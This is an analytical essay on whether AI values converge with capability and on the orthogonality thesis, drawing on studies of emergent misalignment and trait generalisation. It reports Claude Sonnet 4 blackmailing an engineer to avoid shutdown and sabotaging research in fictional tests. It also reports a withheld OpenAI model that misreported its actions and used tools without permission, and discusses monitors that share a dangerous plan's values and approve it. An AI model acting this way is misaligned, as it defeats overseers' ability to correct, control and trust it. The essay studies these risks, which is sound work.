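Emergent misalignment also gives some support to the idea that values converge. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in other ways too, whereas it would change only the model's code if the model's values were independent of one another. A model that writes bad code but is otherwise decent seems harder to produce than one that is bad in several ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in search of a model that learned the narrow habit equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples, so such models don't seem easy to find, though some may exist.

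The broadest evidence comes from *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, including honesty, spitefulness and power-seeking, separately in three models, using instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then measured all the other traits, which typically shifted about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

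Hunter and colleagues identified three clusters among 19 of the traits:

- narcissism, power-seeking, flattery, appetite for risk and claims of superintelligence
- agreeableness and care for the user, opposed to punitiveness and spite
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The same clusters appeared in all three models. The side effects of fine-tuning in one model also predicted those in the others fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that models share concepts as well as some of the links between their values.

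However, two of the three models were the same Qwen model before and after post-training, and all three learned from the same examples. An example written to show spite may also show impatience or arrogance, and any model that learned from it could pick up those traits too. Some of the shared pattern may therefore come from the examples.

Much of the change also had little to do with the trait being trained. Fine-tuning the post-trained Qwen model on examples that showed no particular trait still shifted its traits, by about half as much as a typical side effect. Across many fine-tunes, this model drifted back towards its base version. So part of what looks like a bundle of linked traits may be further training undoing the effects of post-training.

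Training a model to have one trait also changed others in ways we might not expect. Training for cooperation made models more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training a model to claim that it was sentient strengthened its tendency to preserve itself. Correlations between the corresponding traits in people predicted these side effects only weakly (0.32). The side effects also depended on the training method, with a correlation of just 0.42 between those of fine-tuning and those of reinforcement learning.

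Bundling traits reduces the number of combinations of values that are easy to produce. If each of the 19 traits could be high or low independently, there would be 2^19, or 524,288, combinations. If three clusters determined all the traits, there would be only eight. The clusters account for about half of the variation, so the traits can still vary a great deal independently. Even the eight combinations would include a model that was grandiose, spiteful and dishonest, because two models with the same clusters can be at opposite ends of them.

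A combination that is hard to produce may still be possible, at some cost. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that directions for different values overlap in a consistent way across models, and uses the measured overlap to correct for side effects. Suppose the directions for honesty and kindness have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pushing a model's vectors 1 unit along honesty also raises kindness by 0.5. To raise honesty alone by 1, we can push 1.33 units along honesty and 0.67 units against kindness:

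- Honesty changes by 1.33 − 0.67 × 0.5 = 1.
- Kindness changes by 1.33 × 0.5 − 0.67 = 0.

The combined push is about 15 per cent longer than the simple one. If the cosine similarity were 0.9, it would have to be 2.3 times as long, and a longer push is more likely to disrupt the model in other ways.

The bundles also vary with the model and the training data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result.

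Some models hardly changed. The average shift across all behaviours and datasets was 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. Domingues and colleagues think the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of the Qwen model's unusual architecture, so the model may be less resistant than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers adjusted the data without changing its meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

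### Changing conduct but not capability

Utility control has already given some evidence that a model's conduct can be changed without also changing what it can do, and ordinary post-training gives more. Such changes would be hard to make if capability determined values.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets and asked them 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues found no loss of performance on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, neutrality may be more a manner of speaking than a value,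 and the model probably learned it from the chatbot's replies in WildChat.

Harmful training can also leave capability largely intact. In Domingues and colleagues' study, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the six, although its average shift towards bad behaviour was 0.306. But its share of coherent answers fell by 11 percentage points, so the training did some damage that the capability tests did not show.

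A developer's choice of training data affects how widely a change in behavior spreads. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tried to correct misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4. In tests set in fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model had the same knowledge under either name, so the difference must come from which character it was playing.

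The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on these examples brought misbehaviour in the original tests close to zero, even though the AI in them faced no dilemma itself and took no action. The dataset was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on it did best in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a good deal. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer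 to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

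Narrow bad examples generalized widely in some experiments, but narrow good examples did not in this one. This may be because the bad examples reveal more about the character behind them. An adviser who recommends a dangerous drug is probably bad in other ways, but many kinds of character would decline to blackmail someone, including a ruthless one who expected to be caught. Giving the character's reasons for declining narrows down which kind it is. The educational version of the insecure code may work similarly, by giving an innocent reason for a bad act.

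If this is right, developers can change many values at once by teaching a model the principles behind them. Kutasov and colleagues tested only one constitution, but their method doesn't seem to depend on it. Two companies could start with models with the same knowledge, teach them different principles, and end up with models that behave differently in many situations.

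## What does the evidence say about the orthogonality thesis?

If two companies can teach equally knowledgeable models different principles, then models with the same knowledge can differ considerably in their values. This seems to favour the orthogonality thesis, but people use that name for at least three claims, and the same evidence can support one and count against another.

### Three claims under one name

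| Version | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | More or less any final goal can go with any level of intelligence | A proof that high intelligence excludes some ordinary goal, or repeated failures by people who should have been able to combine them |
| Independence | In the systems people build, goals and intelligence are uncorrelated | A reliable trend in goals as capability rises |
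| Equal ease | Any goal is as easy as any other to give a capable system | Goals that take more training than others, or cost more capability |

Bostrom defends the possibility version, which no trend among existing models can refute.

Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. He starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can pursue whatever utility function it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a practical machine with the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal has to believe that the agent would fail to design this machine, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too. The thought experiment makes the denial look rather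 extreme, though it doesn't prove that the machine could exist.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways of disagreeing with him. Incompleteness is the view that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain goals, and a single impossible goal would be enough to establish it. Convergence is the view that all such superintelligences would have one of a few goals. It is much harder to defend because it implies that designers would fail to give a system any other goal even if they foresaw the problem and did everything they could to prevent it. He also asks why systems that don't end up with their designers' intended goal should all deviate from it in the same way.

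These are good objections to universal convergence. But most systems could still end up with similar goals under ordinary training, even if a designer could deliberately build an exception.

Existing experiments fit the possibility version of the thesis. Researchers have changed models' preferences and conduct considerably while leaving most of their measured abilities intact, which shows that models at today's levels of capability can have different values. This is weaker evidence about systems far more intelligent than any that exist.

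The independence version is easier to refute and, taken strictly, is almost certainly false. Bostrom himself expected that knowing who built an agent and what they wanted would help us predict its goals. If the companies with the most capable models also put the most work into post-training, capability and good behaviour will tend to go together, even if capability doesn't improve behaviour. Utility convergence would also be evidence against independence if it survived a correction for noise, but it wouldn't show that capability caused the agreement.

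Bostrom doesn't hold the equal-ease version either, since he thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky describes a strong form of the thesis that comes closer, in which having an intelligent agent pursue a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. An agent that wanted to predict lottery numbers would struggle because lotteries are unpredictable, not because the goal is an odd one for an intelligent agent.

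Training a model toward one trait often changes others, which counts against the claim that all values are equally easy to instill with present training methods. This finding doesn't refute Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which concerns how complicated an agent with a given goal has to be. Such an agent could be simple and still be hard to find through training.

### A more capable model that behaved worse

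In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was more capable than its predecessors but in some respects less trustworthy. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that it was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had got worse in two areas: it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

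The case is a counterexample to the claim that every gain in capability brings better behaviour, but it is very weak evidence against a general trend towards better behaviour. If each new model has a 90 per cent chance of behaving better than the one it replaces, and setbacks are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one setback in ten releases.

We also can't tell from these faults what the model was pursuing, if anything. A builder who knocks down a wall without asking may want to please the owner, finish early or cover up a mistake. Training may have rewarded the model for reporting success, which could have taught it to exaggerate without giving it a new final goal. A model that can work alone for longer also has more opportunities to overstep, so it could do worse on such tests even if its preferences hadn't changed. And since the reported faults concern honesty and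 restraint, we can't tell from them whether the model's preferences between outcomes were becoming more or less like those of other models.

The decision to withhold the model matters for measuring how behaviour changes with capability. Suppose developers train ten highly capable models, find that six behave well, and release only those six. They also release weaker models with the same faults as the other four, because weaker models can do less damage. Researchers who test only released models will find that behaviour improves with capability, but the improvement comes from the developers' choice of what to release. This selection could also make the values of released models look more alike than those of all the models developers train.

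### Would a capable mind discover morality?

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. It leads to an argument that would threaten even the possibility version:

1. There are moral facts.
2. Sufficiently capable minds discover them.
3. Whoever grasps a moral fact is moved to act on it.
4. This motive outweighs the mind's other goals.
5. So sufficiently capable minds come to act on the same moral goals.

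If the first four steps held for every possible mind, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not exist.

Representational convergence can support step 2 at most, and only if moral facts affect the data. Networks learn similar representations of dogs because dogs affect both photographs and sentences. Wrongness would work the same way only if people wrote differently than they would if nothing were really wrong. People who merely shared a strong dislike of torture would write much the same sentences as people who perceived that torture is wrong, and networks trained on those sentences would converge just as well. A realist may still think that people perceive that torture is wrong and that this affects what they write.

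Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar objection to the idea that convergence reveals the structure of reality. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose an activation occurs whenever a network sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. The correlation alone doesn't settle whether the activation represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents anything that is a dog or a badly lit horse. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't help, since the same question arises there. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with the activation and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

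An activation that correlates with cruelty could represent what is wrong, what people call wrong, or what human raters dislike. These usually coincide in training data, so even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show which one they had learned.

A realist could look for cases that do separate them. Suppose researchers trained models only on the writings of people who defended slavery, and the more capable models judged slavery wrong while the weaker ones did not. That would be some evidence that capable minds discover moral facts. But the models might instead have noticed that enslaved people suffer, and applied a rule against cruelty that the writers accepted in other cases.

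Realists can also reply that facts don't need to leave this kind of trace. We don't learn by observation that there is no largest prime number, but any mind that reasons well enough can prove it. A machine able to outwit humanity would need a great deal of mathematics, and realists can argue that it would be strange if its reasoning worked for mathematics but failed for morality.

This is a serious reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer cite representational convergence as support. If minds find moral facts by pure reasoning, the similar representations that networks learn from photographs and text are not the relevant evidence.

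The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect. A faulty proof breaks a rule, and faulty arithmetic can make a bridge collapse, but someone with consistent but evil values may break no rule of logic and build sound bridges. Realists can answer that mathematicians also accept some starting points without proof. But if two minds start from different moral assumptions, better reasoning may only make each outlook more consistent, without bringing them closer together.

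### Does knowing what is right make an agent do it?

Mathematics doesn't support step 3, because someone can know that there is no largest prime without wanting anything as a result. Hume's followers think the same is true of moral beliefs, and that an agent that believes stealing is wrong will refrain only if it also has a suitable desire, such as not wanting to do wrong.

Realists often answer with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom discusses. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he will mind the suffering as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. If he is right, someone can be irrational in what they want as well as in how they pursue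 it, and a fully rational agent might give up some of its goals.

Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but points out that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what the thesis means by intelligence. Similarly, he argues that even if fully understanding a moral fact always moved an agent to act on it, a superb planner could lack the faculty needed to understand it that fully.

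This defence relies partly on a narrow definition of intelligence. A realist may find it odd that a mind able to learn almost anything else would have this one gap. However, the gap might barely limit what the mind can do. To predict or deceive people, it would only need to know which acts they believe are wrong, and that is an ordinary fact about people.

The behaviour of current models can't easily settle the dispute. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, misbehaved more in fictional tests when the AI in the story had a different name, although the model's moral knowledge was the same. A Humean will say this knowledge didn't motivate the model, while a realist can say the model knew what people call wrong without really grasping that it is wrong. But if a model that fails to act on a moral fact never counts as having grasped it, step 3 becomes true by definition. Step 2 then becomes much harder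 to establish, because accurate moral reasoning wouldn't show that a model had grasped a moral fact unless the model also acted well.

### Are some goals cheaper than others?

Even if every goal is possible, training may make some much more likely than others. *Orthogonality is expensive* gives a computational reason. It distinguishes orthogonality in design (someone could build an agent for any goal) from orthogonality at runtime (a single agent could switch between goals while operating), and argues that switching takes a lot of computation.

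An agent that can switch goals easily has three separate parts. A world model predicts the results of each action, a reward function scores those results, and a planner searches for the actions with the best score. Changing the agent's goal only requires replacing the reward function. But the search takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length.

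Developers can avoid most of this work by training a network to produce a good action directly. The network then learns habits that are good for one goal but may be useless for another. It may also never learn facts that don't affect its reward. For example, a network trained to drive one bus route quickly might know every traffic light on the way but nothing about the sights a tourist would want to see.

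In a network like this, goals and knowledge are hard to separate. That counts against the idea that we can attach any goal to any existing system without added difficulty. Separately trained systems could still have different goals, because a developer could train one network to drive quickly and another to show tourists the sights.

One reader of the essay objected that orthogonality in design had always been the core of the thesis, so the essay's argument did not refute the thesis. Another thought that language models are still quite flexible, because they can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have. The second objection is consistent with the finding that one Llama model could answer with the preferences of politicians who disagree about almost everything.

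A third reader suggested that which goals are easy to instil depends on the work a system is trained to do. Friendly conversation is easy to instil in a chat model and power-seeking is hard, while the reverse may be true of a system that learns by playing long strategic games. If so, there is good reason to reject the claim that all goals are equally easy to instil, but to expect similar goals only among systems that developers train for similar work. The goals that are easy to instil could change as developers move from chat models to systems that plan over long periods.

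### Does competition favour particular goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which is influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, makes the bolder claim that when agents improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence for its own sake have an advantage over those with narrow goals. On this view, if advanced systems tend towards one goal, it would be greater intelligence. The paper accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality.

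The reasoning is that a narrow goal is a burden. As a paperclip maximizer's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that this goal was an accident of its training. It also has to refuse any change to itself that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that simply wanted to become more intelligent would avoid many of these problems.

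The burden's effect depends on its size and on how long the competition lasts. Suppose one agent puts all its gains into growth and grows by 10 per cent a round, while another spends 1 per cent of its gains on paperclips and grows by 9.9 per cent. The first agent is about 10 per cent larger than the second after 100 rounds, and about two and a half times as large after 1,000.

A patient paperclip maximizer could avoid even this loss by making no paperclips until it had won. It would pursue intelligence as eagerly as its rival, but as a means of making paperclips. The essay argues in response that motives also have to survive unforeseen situations and changes in the agent's concepts, and that an agent that values intelligence directly may cope better. This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements to support it.

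The competition might also end early if one system gained enough power to suppress all its rivals before selection had much effect. The winner's goal would then be arbitrary. The essay treats this as the crux of the disagreement and answers that keeping power would still be very hard and require constant vigilance and intelligence. But a paperclip maximizer could be that intelligent without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

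Selection doesn't always favor intelligence. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and that programs that use few resources and copy themselves quickly might outcompete a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

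The essay also treats human history as weak evidence. Evolution gave people drives for food, status and exploration, and intelligence transformed these narrow goals into pursuits such as rocketry, mathematics and chess. But people with much the same drives have also founded monasteries, campaigned for animals and built the casinos of Las Vegas, so the example is better evidence that goals change with intelligence than that they converge.

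The essay usefully lists observations that would count against it, including self-modifying systems that protect the goals they started with. GPT-4o's core values stayed stable in Stroganov's experiment, but this is weak evidence against the essay because the model could change only its instructions and had no competitors.

### The same means to different ends

Bostrom expects many agents to pursue intelligence, resources and better technology, whatever their final goals. We could easily mistake these shared pursuits for a shared final goal.

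Two developers may want the same plot of land, one for a school and the other for a casino. Both will try to raise money and study the local planning rules. They get in each other's way because their means are almost identical. Two artificial agents that each wanted more computing power could be rivals for the same reason, even if, as the selection argument predicts, each valued its own intelligence for its own sake.

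One of Bostrom's instrumental goals, protecting one's final goals from change, works against convergence in values. Most agents have a reason to pursue it, and if they all do, any differences between their final goals will remain.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it. It might also drop part of its goal if that part is too unlikely to matter to justify the storage it takes up. Adopting promise-keeping is one way agents with different final goals could come to share one, although the shared goal would cover only part of what they want.

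We can tell a means from an end by looking at what happens when the means stops being useful. Someone who saves money to buy a house will usually save less after buying it, while a miser will keep saving. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because that is the best way to do so. It would turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system shares human values when that behaviour also helps the system achieve its own goals.

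Agents with different goals are less certain to pursue the same means than Bostrom's argument suggests. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that something can help with many goals without being something that agents will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that artificial agents would disempower humanity, one has to show both that power would be useful to them and that they would be willing to disempower people to get it.

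Thorstad also objects that the best-known theorems about power-seeking assume very little about the people who design the agents. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a theorem that ignores those choices may show only that designers need to make choices. Many of the theorems also concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation, but existing models already reproduce many human moral judgements.

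This means that whether artificial agents all seek power depends partly on what else they value. If so, we can't predict what advanced systems will do from instrumental reasoning alone, because their final goals also affect which means they choose. None of this shows that these agents will have scruples.

### What would convergence be worth?

Even if the final goals of advanced systems converged, the result could be bad for people. For example, most people would reject GPT-4o's preference for saving Japanese lives over American ones, and it would be no more acceptable if every model had it. If the selection argument is right, systems could converge on increasing their own intelligence and be indifferent to whether people survive.

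Agreement would also make it harder for models to check one another. Suppose three models monitor a fourth, and each misses one dangerous plan in ten. If they fail independently, only one dangerous plan in a thousand will get past all three. If they always miss the same plans, one in ten will get past them, so two of the monitors add nothing. Monitors that share the fourth model's values might also recognise a dangerous plan and approve of it.

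Convergence on good values would help a great deal. Developers could make mistakes in training and still get a decent system, and tests of one model would be a better guide to the next. But people disagree about which values are good, and models already seem to differ from one another much less than people do. If all models had the average person's priorities, someone with an unusual but reasonable view on something like how to weigh tradition against freedom might find no model that shared it.
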